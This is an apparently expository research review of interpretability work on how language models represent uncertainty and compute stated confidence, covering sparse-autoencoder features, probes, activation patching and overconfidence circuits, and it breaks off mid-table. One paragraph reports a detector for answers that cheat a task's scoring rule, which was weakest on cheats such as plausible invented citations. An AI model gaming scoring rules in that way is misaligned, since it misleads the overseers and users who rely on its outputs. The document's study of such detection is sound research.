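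$$z = \sigma\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here σ is a function that sets weak entries to zero, and the W's and b's are weights and constants that training adjusts to keep the reconstruction close to x. Each entry of z is a feature. For Llama-3.1-8B, a published set of SAEs turns the 4,096 numbers at each layer into 32,768 features.

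In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B about 7,000 four-option exam questions. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities for the four options. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the rest.

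They then looked for features that were significantly more active in one group than another. Comparing uncertain right answers with confident right answers identified uncertainty features, and comparing confident wrong answers with confident right answers identified incorrectness features. They labeled a feature "confounded" if it passed both tests. They also repeated the sorting with a looser rule that split all the questions at the median entropy.

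| | Uncertainty only | Incorrectness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in Llama-3.1-8B | 700 | 255 | 102 |
| Share that kept its category under the looser rule | 38.7% | 7.5% | 90.2% |
| Features in Gemma-2-9B | 7,766 | 3,778 | 934 |
| Share that kept its category under the looser rule | 61.1% | 16.4% | 63.1% |

Under the looser rule, only about 19 of Llama's 255 "incorrectness only" features kept their label, and most of the others moved into the group that tracks both incorrectness and uncertainty. Patel and colleagues argue that the strict rule picks out the cleanest examples. But a feature counts as "incorrectness only" when a test finds no link with uncertainty, and the test can miss a real link if the groups are too small. The looser rule uses twice as many questions, so its results suggest that many of these features also track uncertainty.

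To find out what the features do, the researchers suppressed them one at a time at the last token. They set a feature to zero, calculated how much this changed the SAE's reconstruction, and added that change to the real activation. Suppressing an incorrectness feature changed accuracy by an average of only −0.03 percentage points over 137 features in Llama and −0.01 over 195 in Gemma. The largest drop from suppressing a single uncertainty feature was 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma.

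Their conclusion that incorrectness features are inert and uncertainty features essential is too strong on both counts. Testing features one at a time can hide their importance, as it did for the answer probabilities in Kamath and colleagues' calibrator. In Llama, 63 of the 160 uncertainty features tested could each be suppressed without reducing accuracy. Suppressing all 63 together barely changed accuracy but reduced entropy by 0.38.

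The researchers selected 55 confounded features in Llama by suppressing each feature alone and keeping those for which entropy fell but accuracy did not. They then suppressed all 55 together on new questions. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%, and average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205. Suppressing random features chosen by the same rule had almost no effect. In Gemma, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

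Patel and colleagues describe these features as detrimental to output quality, but suppressing them seems to harm calibration. With an average entropy of 0.205, the average probability of the top answer must be at least 0.85, because the combined probability of the other answers can't exceed the entropy divided by 2 ln 2 (about 1.39). The model gets only 63% of its answers right, so it is overconfident by at least 22 points. The suppressed features seem to have been lowering confidence, often appropriately. This is supported by the finding that the activity of three confounded features predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.79.

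All these results depend on the SAE. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. In Llama-3-8B, reconstructions preserved the predictions much better at later layers than at earlier ones, though GPT-2 Small showed little difference between layers. The differences Patel and colleagues found between their groups also grew in later layers, which may partly reflect better reconstructions. The growth may also reflect how they defined uncertainty, because they derived it from the model's output, and features just before the output are bound to track it closely.

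### A few dimensions without names

Looking for a single feature may also be a mistake. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that says Australia's capital is Sydney represents the error internally. They gave 11 models, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, right and wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions, and trained probes to tell the answers apart. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, but each feature from existing SAEs explained less than 6% of the variance.

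The information nevertheless occupied only a few dimensions. Probes restricted to the directions most closely related to correctness performed best with two to eight dimensions and worse with more. For the smallest GPT-2 model, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, because the extra dimensions mostly added noise.

Within those dimensions, a very simple rule worked about as well as a trained probe. It compares an activation's distance from the average right answer, d_c, with its distance from the average wrong answer, d_i:

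$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-d_c}}{e^{-d_c} + e^{-d_i}}$$

If the distances are 2 and 3, the result is 0.73. This rule shows how the score separates right from wrong answers, but not what the dimensions represent. Cho and colleagues leave that open because their method identifies the space the dimensions span, not the individual axes. Rotating the axes within that space would give equally good predictions, so there is no reason to name any of them.

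The probes also detected whether text supplied by the researchers was correct, not how confident the model was in answers it had chosen itself. A probe trained on one question set performed poorly on others, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66, probably because it had learned something specific to that set. Training on several sets raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

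### Naming kinds of uncertainty

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) starts from the names of four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information), conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. It then looks for matching directions in the model's activations, so there is no trained probe to interpret and no need for labels marking answers as right or wrong.

The anchor words come from published lists of 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty. A separate language model sorts the words into the four categories by meaning. "Unclear" is an anchor for ambiguity, "unknown" for incompleteness, "contradictory" for conflicting evidence and "doubtful" for general uncertainty. The certainty words include "unquestionably" and less obvious choices such as "yep" and "dignified".

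The next step is to find a direction in the residual stream for each word. The unembedding links words to the final layer only, so Braun and colleagues use the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number in the final layer when one number in an earlier layer changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many ordinary texts, and over the current and later token positions, gives a matrix J̄ for each layer. The direction for a word a is then

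$$g_a = \bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\bar{J}\bigr)^{\top} e_a$$

where W_U is the unembedding, γ contains the network's own scaling factors, and e_a picks out the word. Suppose that raising the first number at layer 40 by one unit raises the logit of "unclear" by 0.6 on average, and raising the second raises it by 0.8. The direction for "unclear" then starts (0.6, 0.8). Moving the activations that way makes the model more disposed to write "unclear", now or later.

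For each category, the researchers average the directions of the uncertainty words and subtract the average for the certainty words. They then adjust the four results to make them perpendicular. The space these directions span is the U-Space. Projecting the activation at a token onto them gives four values, α_1 to α_4, which the method converts into positive scores:

$$s_c = \ln\bigl(1 + e^{2\alpha_c/\lVert \alpha \rVert}\bigr)$$

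Dividing each score by the total gives the category's share, and doing this at every token produces a map of the answer. Braun and colleagues map Qwen3.5's answer to whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. In the statement that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, the map marks "specifies" as incompleteness. It also marks "play" as ambiguity and "love" as conflicting evidence.

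The map shows the mix of categories but not the amount of uncertainty, because dividing by ‖α‖ removes the strength of the signal. Even a token with hardly any uncertainty gets shares. The formula also compresses the shares, never giving any category more than about 60%. An activation that points exactly along the ambiguity direction gets 51% for ambiguity and about 16% for each of the others.

To score the whole answer, the method multiplies the length of the vector s, taken at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, by the average entropy of the model's token probabilities. Braun and colleagues tested this on three open reasoning models with four benchmarks, ranging from trivia to olympiad mathematics. They also compared responses of similar length, because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. The AUROCs below come from that comparison.

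| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Average entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| U-Space alone | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| U-Space and entropy combined | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |
| Best competing method | 0.662 | 0.691 | 0.636 |

The combination scored highest for every model, by 0.02 to 0.05. The method did equally well on the 77% of Gemma 4's reasoning texts that contained none of the uncertainty words, so it does more than count words of doubt. It also worked better than trained probes on new material. Linear probes averaged AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 on the benchmark that supplied their training data, but only 0.62 to 0.66 on the others. A developer with labelled answers to similar questions would still do better with an ordinary probe. The U-Space score also isn't a calibrated probability, so a separate calibrator would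 have to convert it into one, such as 0.7.

### Causes or labels?

When the map marks an answer as ambiguous, the AUROCs are not evidence that ambiguity made the model uncertain, because the overall score combines all four categories into one number. That score could predict errors well even if the method confused every category with every other.

Better evidence comes from pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. The ambiguous version says that "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, and the clear version says that the morning van was. Braun and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over 12 such pairs and looked for the words whose directions matched it best. "Ambiguous" ranked second among 248,320 vocabulary items. For pairs with conflicting sources, the top matches included "controversial", and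 for pairs with missing information, they included words for being unable to do something. None of these words appeared in the prompts, so Qwen3.5 seems to distinguish these situations. The differences for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence overlap, though, with cosines of 0.51 to 0.65 between them.

To test causation, the researchers added one category's direction to Qwen3.5's activations while it read a question or reasoned about it. In their examples, the model began to hesitate over simple questions, but they don't report how often this happens across a large set. The test is also partly circular, because they chose directions that make words such as "unclear" more likely. Adding enough of one should therefore make the model write hesitantly, whatever normally causes its uncertainty.

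A related experiment shows how a detector's label can misstate what it detects. It used the same construction to detect answers that cheat on a task's scoring rule, taking the anchor words from the model's own activations. The detector separated cheating answers from honest ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90. But the anchors were words like "joke" and "bizarre", and the detector was weakest on cheats that looked normal, such as plausible invented citations. It was detecting how strange an answer looked, which often accompanies cheating.

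For now, the U-Space categories are best treated as labels. A test of whether they also explain the model's confidence could start with an example from the paper, in which Qwen3.5 calculates how many issues a "biweekly" newsletter has per year. If ambiguity lowers its confidence, changing the word to "fortnightly" should raise confidence and reduce the ambiguity score, while adding an irrelevant fact should do neither. Removing the ambiguity direction from the activations should also raise confidence on the original question, and by more than removing a random direction would.

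### Information the network may not use

Miao and Ungar conclude that poor verbal calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", and they steer the model's stated confidence towards their probe's estimate. The geometry example suggests that the network may instead represent a problem's topic without representing how often it fails on that topic. The probe learns the failure rate from labelled attempts, which the network is never given. In that case, the network contains no estimate to read out, and the missing knowledge is in the probe.

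Even a real internal estimate might have no effect on stated confidence. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the later layers calculate stated confidence from the second coordinate alone. A probe that reads the first coordinate would predict stated confidence with a correlation of 0.9, but changing that coordinate would not change stated confidence.

Removing information doesn't always show whether the network uses it, either. When Cho and colleagues erased the directions that separate right answers from wrong ones, their probes fell to chance, which shows only that the probes needed those directions. Their steering experiment is better evidence about the network, because pushing activations along the correctness direction changed Qwen2-7B's rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points. But an effect on answers doesn't establish an effect on confidence. To explain why "Canberra" got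 0.7, a researcher would have to change the activations that supposedly carry the confidence, keep the question and answer the same, and check whether the 0.7 changes.

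## Tracing where stated confidence is computed

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (ICML 2026), Kumaran and colleagues used tests of this kind to investigate when a model computes its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model does so only when prompted for a rating. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it evaluates the answer automatically, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it when prompted for a rating.

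They also asked what the rating is based on. On a first-order account, verbal confidence is a readout of the signal that produced the answer, which for a language model means the token probabilities. On a second-order account, it comes from a separate evaluation of the finished answer. This question is independent of when the confidence is computed. A model could store its token probabilities as soon as it has answered, or it could evaluate the answer from scratch when someone asks.

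### The newline after the answer

Gemma 3 27B first answered trivia questions. For each question, a second prompt contained the question and the model's answer, followed by a newline, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon. The rating began at the next token and was one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Without any calibration intervention, the ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

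The newline matters because each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it. When the network processes the newline, it has the question and the answer but not the request for a rating, so if it evaluates the answer there, it does so without being prompted to.

The paper describes this as confidence arising during answer generation, which is a little too strong. The answer was already in the prompt, and the newline comes after it. The researchers argue that reading a text produces the same activations as writing it, but this holds only if all the preceding text is identical. Gemma originally wrote its answers after a prompt that began with the confidence instructions, but in the main experiments those instructions came later. The main experiments' prompt also began by announcing an answer the model had given before, which may hint that a review is coming.

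### Steering, patching and ablation

For the steering experiment, the researchers took 25 right answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". They averaged the activations in each group and used the difference as a confidence direction. They then added or subtracted this direction at one position and layer while Gemma rated other answers. If Gemma computes confidence only at the final colon, the newline should contain no confidence information, so steering there should not change the rating.

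Steering at the newline worked in both directions, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but later in the network, at layers 30 to 35. Cached retrieval predicts this order, since the network must store the information before retrieving it. Steering at the token just after the newline, a control position, had no effect. Steering at the last token of the answer did work, so the evaluation may begin before the newline.

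The patching experiment tested whether the newline carries enough information to restore a rating. The researchers took 200 answers with high ratings and replaced the input vectors for the answer tokens with averages from other questions. With the answer unreadable, Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activation at one position and layer, leaving everything else corrupted, and calculated

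$$\text{recovery} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{corrupted}}}{c_{\text{original}} - c_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where c is the stated confidence. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the token after it. If corruption had lowered a rating from 0.85 to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3% would bring it back to about 0.24. Restoring the final colon at late layers recovered nearly everything, but that was bound to happen, because the last layer turns the activation at the colon directly into the rating.

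A recovery of 24.3% is a lot for one position in one layer, but it leaves most of the confidence unexplained. The rest could depend on the newline's activations at other layers, or it could bypass the newline. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism in the settings they tested, though not the only one. The patching result is compatible with this view but doesn't show that cached retrieval is dominant.

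The paper also describes an ablation that replaced the newline's activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers, leaving the answer intact. This disrupted some of the ratings, with the largest effect again at layer 25. Ablating the final colon had an effect only from about layer 30. The paper presents these results as evidence that both positions are necessary, but a partial disruption shows only that the newline contributes.

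### Swapping activations between questions

Restoring the newline's activation also restores information about the answer's content. To separate content from confidence, the researchers inserted the newline activation from one question (the donor) into the run for another (the recipient). They matched donors and recipients on question and answer length.

Any swap brings in content from the donor and may disrupt the rating, so the test is to compare donors with different confidence levels in the same recipients. If, hypothetically, a high-confidence recipient's rating falls by 0.05 with a high-confidence donor and by 0.25 with a low-confidence donor, the extra 0.20 comes from something associated with the donor's low confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found such differences in both directions, with the largest effects at layer 26. Low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence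 recipients, and high-confidence donors raised those of low-confidence recipients. Swaps at the token after the newline showed no such pattern.

The researchers conclude that the newline doesn't merely encode content that correlates with confidence, but I don't think the swaps can rule that out. Suppose the newline records how familiar the subject is, and later layers use familiarity to work out a rating. Donors with high confidence would then tend to come from familiar subjects, and inserting their activations would raise the recipient's rating, as the researchers observed. The swaps rule out content unrelated to the donor's confidence, but they can't distinguish a finished estimate from the information used to compute one. A better test would use donors that match the recipient on topic and familiarity but differ in confidence.

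### Blocking the flow of information

At each position, an attention head assigns weights to earlier positions, and setting one of these weights to zero stops information from passing directly between the two positions. The researchers used this to trace the route from the answer to the rating. They started with the long prompt from the other experiments, then switched to a short one that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and has far fewer tokens between the newline and the final colon. With the short prompt, they blocked attention in 12 consecutive layers at a time. The table gives the share of ratings that changed, or the peak share where the effect varied by layer.

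| Blocked link | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% | about 10% |
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% | about 10% |
| Final colon to the newline | about 21% | no effect beyond the control |
| Newline to the answer | about 20% | not reported |
| All later tokens to the newline | not reported | 20% |
| All later tokens to the last answer token | not reported | 50% |
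| All later tokens except the newline to the last answer token | not reported | 20% |

With the short prompt, blocking the newline's access to the answer had the largest effect at layers 22 to 28, and blocking the final colon's access to the newline had the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Information therefore seems to flow from the answer to the newline and then to the colon. However, blocking the second link changed ratings only about 11 percentage points more often than the control did.

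With the long prompt, blocking that same link had no additional effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travels indirectly, through the instructions, which put more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon. The other results for the long prompt support this. Preventing every later token from drawing on the newline changed 20% of ratings. Cutting off the last answer token changed 50%, but only 20% if the newline could still access it. Cutting off the whole answer changed 70%, or 40% if the newline still had access. The newline can therefore carry much of the information needed for the rating.

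The evidence favours storage at the newline as a major route, but some just-in-time computation is still possible, although the researchers say these experiments rule it out. The experiments do provide good evidence that the model doesn't compute the confidence at the final colon directly from the question and answer. But the instruction tokens also come after the request begins, and the model can use information from the answer there too. Some of the evaluation could happen at those tokens, in response to the request, before the result reaches the colon. The 20% of ratings that changed even when the newline had full access to the last answer token are consistent with this.

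### Token probabilities or a separate evaluation?

To find out what the newline stores, Kumaran and colleagues compared its activations with six measures of the answer's token log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, the six measures explained 10% of the variance in verbal confidence. The newline's activation at layer 40 explained another 38%.

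Elsewhere, the paper gives a much higher R² for the newline, about 0.75. The figures differ for two reasons. The 38% is only what the newline adds to the 10% explained by the log-probabilities, for a combined fit of 48%, whereas 0.75 is the fit for the activations alone. The two analyses also penalised large weights differently. The one that gave 38% used a fixed penalty, which was probably too weak to stop a probe with 5,376 inputs and about 2,400 training examples from fitting noise. The one that gave 0.75 used a penalty tuned on another position's activations. If 0.75 is right, the newline adds at least 65 points to the log-probabilities, so 38% is probably an underestimate.

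Layer 40 is also probably too late for measuring what the rating uses. The final colon takes information from the newline mainly at layers 30 to 36, and changes to the newline have their largest effects around layer 25, so information that appears in the newline only at layer 40 probably has little effect on the rating. A comparison at the earlier layers would be more relevant to the mechanism.

The researchers' other evidence comes from the colon just before the answer, where the network produces the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, patching and ablation there had no effect on the rating, and probes at that position predicted verbal confidence only weakly, with an R² of about 0.2. If the rating were a readout of the first token's probability, one would expect these interventions to change it at least somewhat. This test doesn't cover the probabilities of later tokens,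 which the network produces at positions within the answer.

The position before the answer is sometimes relevant to confidence. In the multiple-choice abstention study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, activations at that position contained information about verbal confidence that the calibrated probabilities lacked. A model can see all the options before it picks one, so it may be able to do more of the evaluation in advance.

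These results are strong evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which verbal confidence only reflects the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They are weaker evidence against a richer account in which confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over other answers, because the six measures don't capture that spread. An answer with probability 0.4 would have the same six measures whether it had one rival at 0.35 or dozens of weak ones. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that models trained to predict their own accuracy partly track how concentrated their beliefs are over the possible answers, and concludes that this signal doesn't come from the network's output. A similar signal could explain part of what the newline stores, without any separate judgement of whether the answer fits the question.

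### Other models and longer reasoning

The main pattern also appeared in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice exam questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had weaker effects in Qwen. A prompt asking for a number from 0 to 100 gave similar results to the prompt with ten phrases. The researchers didn't test paraphrases of these prompts, or instructions to respond confidently or uncertainly.

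In most of the experiments, the model was told to answer and rate its confidence without reasoning. Only Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, reasoned step by step before answering, and it still rated its confidence directly. Patching and swapping at the newline changed its ratings, but ablating the newline had no more effect than the control. Probes found information about confidence throughout the reasoning, with more towards the end, so the model could have drawn on the reasoning directly when the newline was unavailable. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low ratings to study.

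Evidence from other researchers is mixed and mostly indirect. *DualStake* (2026) studies agents that report their confidence in the evidence as they search for information. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, replacing an activation at an earlier position with the average from correctly answered questions shifted the final confidence, especially at middle layers. This generally shifted it more than inserting an activation from a random question did. The result supports the idea that stated confidence depends on an earlier internal state. But the agent had already been asked for its confidence in the evidence, so the result doesn't show that the state forms automatically. The effect was also weaker and less consistent in the base model.

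*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) casts doubt on how much stated confidence depends on reasoning. It masked increasing shares of the reasoning in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Confidence fell modestly as masking increased to 75%, then rose again when all the reasoning was masked. These models may be reporting a habitual level of confidence. The finding doesn't contradict the Gemma experiments, which mostly involved no written reasoning, but it is a reason not to assume that every model retrieves an evaluation of its work.

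Some models may have little to retrieve when they state their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites earlier work in which probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, while verbal confidence on the same questions was near chance. Gemma 3 27B's ratings were at least moderately informative, and the same mechanism may not operate in models with uninformative ratings.

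### Can the stored signal detect errors?

If a model evaluates its answers separately from producing them, it should sometimes detect that an answer is wrong. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested this on 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B answered each question and rated its confidence. It then received its answer again, judged whether that answer was correct, and gave a second answer.

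The paper argues that a purely first-order system can't detect its own errors, because it always gives the answer with the highest probability. This is true only if there are two options. Suppose a system gives Canberra a probability of 0.4, Sydney 0.35 and Melbourne 0.25. It would choose Canberra, but it could also conclude from the same numbers that this answer is probably wrong. Error detection alone therefore doesn't establish a second-order process. A more useful test is whether something other than the token probabilities predicts which errors the model will detect.

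Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The mean log-probability of the answer predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding verbal confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers, log-probability predicted the verdicts at close to chance, while verbal confidence reached an AUROC of about 0.7. Whatever leads Gemma to flag some of its errors is apparently related to its stated confidence but not to the probability of the answer's tokens.

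A probe at the newline did better still, with an AUROC of 0.96 among wrong answers in the main comparison. Because the newline comes before the request for a verdict, this is further evidence that Gemma begins an evaluation before it is asked for one. But the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, including when Gemma endorses a mistake, rather than whether the answer is right. Its output had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

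The researchers then repeated the patching experiment, this time measuring how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones (d′, which is 0 when there is no separation). Corrupting the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, a recovery of about 74%. This is three times the recovery for confidence ratings, though the two percentages aren't directly comparable because they come from different measures and different sets of answers.

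Ablating the newline alone had no effect on error detection at any layer. Ablating the last answer token greatly impaired it at early and middle layers. Around layer 27, ablating both positions lowered d′ to 0.31, compared with 0.82 for ablating the last answer token alone. The newline apparently holds a copy of information that is also available at the last answer token. This copy can support error detection when the answer is corrupted, but is otherwise unnecessary in Gemma. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

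The paper's boldest claim is that the newline encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its mistake. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the newline predicted which second answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while verbal confidence and the other outputs were near chance. This is weak evidence, because a control using only the wording and length of the question and answer reached 0.585. The result was much stronger, with an AUROC of 0.86, when the task was to judge how two sentences relate. But the probe directions for predicting successful corrections had almost nothing in common between the two tasks, and probes trained on one task worked poorly on the other, so there may be no general signal for whether the model can fix a mistake.

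### From the mechanism to one score

Suppose Gemma answers "Canberra" and rates its confidence as "Very good chance", which covers 0.7 to 0.8. On the cached retrieval account, the newline draws on the answer at around layers 22 to 28, and the result reaches the final colon by about layer 36, either directly or through the instructions. The last layer then turns the colon's activation into the phrase. This explains where and when the rating arises. The experiments support this explanation on average across hundreds of answers, but a researcher could also test it on this one by replacing the newline's activation with one from a similar question that got a low rating. If the rating for "Canberra" falls well below the rating produced by a replacement from a high-confidence question, the newline's activation contributed to it.

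The mechanism explains much less about why Gemma's state at the newline led to a stated confidence of 0.7 instead of 0.4. That state might reflect stored information that Canberra is the capital, the familiarity of the word pair, or the lack of a strong alternative such as Sydney. Any of these could produce the same activation along the confidence direction.

The meaning of that direction is also uncertain. Kumaran found that the model's state after the answer reflects whether the model will later commit to that answer more than whether the answer is correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) likewise reports that the circuit behind inflated confidence responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is right. Both findings fit poorly with the idea that confidence comes simply from comparing the answer with information stored in the network.

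Combining patching with changes to the evidence could identify some of the reasons for a confidence rating. Before the question, a researcher could add a sentence saying that Sydney is Australia's largest city, and record how far the rating for "Canberra" falls. They could then insert the newline's activation from that run into the original run. If the rating falls by a similar amount, the newline's activation carries most of the effect of mentioning Sydney. An irrelevant sentence of the same length would serve as a control. This would link a piece of evidence to an internal state and a rating, which none of the experiments so far have done.

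## Calibrating a model by changing its internal components

The tools that locate a confidence computation can also change it. If a researcher finds the components that push a model's confidence ratings up and weakens them, the intervention suggests that these components made confidence too high. That explanation still needs testing, because a change can lower expected calibration error (ECE) without making confidence more informative.

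### Neurons that work like a temperature

Some components regulate confidence without outside intervention. A neuron is one entry in an MLP's hidden layer. When active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines a few final-layer neurons that add unusually large vectors yet have almost no direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these "entropy neurons" probably do something useful.

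Their effect depends on a step between the last layer and the unembedding, called layer normalisation. Leaving out some learned constants, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)}$$

where sd is the standard deviation of the numbers in x. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This increases the standard deviation, so normalisation shrinks everything else in the vector, and the logits move closer together.

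If an entropy neuron adds a vector perpendicular to the existing one and √3 times as long, the total length doubles, by Pythagoras. The logits of 4, 2 and 1 from the temperature scaling example would then fall to about 2, 1 and 0.5, as they do with a temperature of 2. Unlike a fitted temperature, the neuron's activation depends on the text.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, then repeated the test with the divisor in the normalisation step held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. They found similar neurons in other models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also found a second kind of neuron that moves the model's output probabilities towards or away from each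 token's overall frequency in the training text.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row. Preventing the neuron from exceeding its average activation in the first half reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation close to its first-half level. For repeated text, we can therefore trace part of the model's confidence from the repetition, through these heads and this neuron, to the output probabilities.

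This explanation applies to token probabilities, not verbal confidence. Entropy neurons rescale the logits with little effect on their order, so they will rarely change a model's stated confidence rating if the model always writes the most probable one.

### Finding the components behind high ratings

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the components that inflate verbal confidence. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from three datasets and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The search method needs a quantity that varies smoothly, which a written rating does not, so the researchers used the logits at the last position before the rating:

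$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} \mathrm{logit}(c) - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} \mathrm{logit}(c)$$

H contains six high ratings from 70 to 99, L contains six low ratings from 0 to 30, and only the first token of each rating is used. If the average logit is 12 for the high ratings and 7 for the low ones, D is 5. Taking the difference cancels any change that shifts all the logits equally.

Next, whenever a model had answered wrongly, the researchers made a second prompt that replaced its answer with the correct one. For instance, they replaced "architect", a model's answer for Henry Feilden's occupation, with "politician". On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the change in D correlated with the change in the stated rating at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

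The researchers then kept only the questions where the right answer sharply lowered D, which are cases where the model rates its own wrong answer above the right one. When they repeated the search on questions where the right answer raised D, the top ten components were all different. The components they first found may therefore explain little about ratings outside the selected group.

To find the components, the researchers treated the network as a graph. An edge connects the output of one component, a, to the input of a later one, b, and its score is

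$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}\frac{\partial D}{\partial\,\mathrm{input}_b}\bigg|_{x_k}\cdot\bigl(\mathrm{out}_a^{\mathrm{own}} - \mathrm{out}_a^{\mathrm{true}}\bigr)$$

The bracket is the difference in a's output between the prompt with the model's own answer and the prompt with the true one. The slope measures how much a small change in b's input changes D. If a's output differs by 2 units, and each unit raises D by 0.3, the edge scores 0.6. The method averages the slope over five points between the two prompts because a slope at one point can be close to zero even for an important component.

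The highest-scoring components were mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, they were nearly all MLP blocks from the last third of the network. In Llama, two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 also ranked highly. At least eight of the top ten components for PopQA recurred on the other datasets.

Two tests then checked the edges. The sufficiency test kept only the highest-scoring edges and measured how much of the difference in D between the two prompts survived. With 2,000 to 3,000 edges, more than 70% survived, and the share levelled off above 85%. The necessity test removed the top 3,000 edges, less than 0.6% of the total, and D fell by 74–79%. For Qwen on PopQA, it fell from 10.05 to 2.13.

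These results show that the selected edges carry most of the signal, but not where it comes from. The researchers tested individual components only at the final token, just before the model writes its rating. Late components are bound to matter there, as at the final colon in Gemma, even if the model cached its confidence earlier. Several early MLPs in Llama had no effect in this test, and the researchers conclude that they only relay information. These MLPs could instead affect the confidence at the answer's tokens, which the test didn't cover.

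The individual effects also overlap. For Qwen on PopQA, replacing the top ten components one at a time lowered D by a total of 20.3, but replacing all ten together lowered it by only 8.5. This could happen if some of the components form a chain. If three components pass a signal along in sequence, replacing any one of them stops it, so adding up the three effects counts the same signal three times.

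A further control tested what the components respond to. The researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute:

| Substitute for the model's answer | Example | Change in D | Top-ten components shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| The right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Another wrong answer of the same type | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
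| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

"Board game" lowered the signal for high confidence as much as the correct answer did, so the researchers conclude that the circuit responds to the model's own answer, right or wrong. This fits the earlier finding that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. The conclusion also makes "overconfidence circuit" a questionable name. The researchers looked for the circuit only in wrong answers, so the same components may also produce high ratings for right answers, where high confidence is appropriate.

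### What happens when the components are weakened

The researchers weakened the top ten components in two ways. Ablation replaced each component's output at the final token with a fixed average from the prompts containing the right answer. Steering subtracted a fixed overconfidence direction multiplied by a strength α. The table gives ECE followed by the Brier score, and the steering scores are for the α with the lowest ECE.

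| Model and questions | Before | Ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
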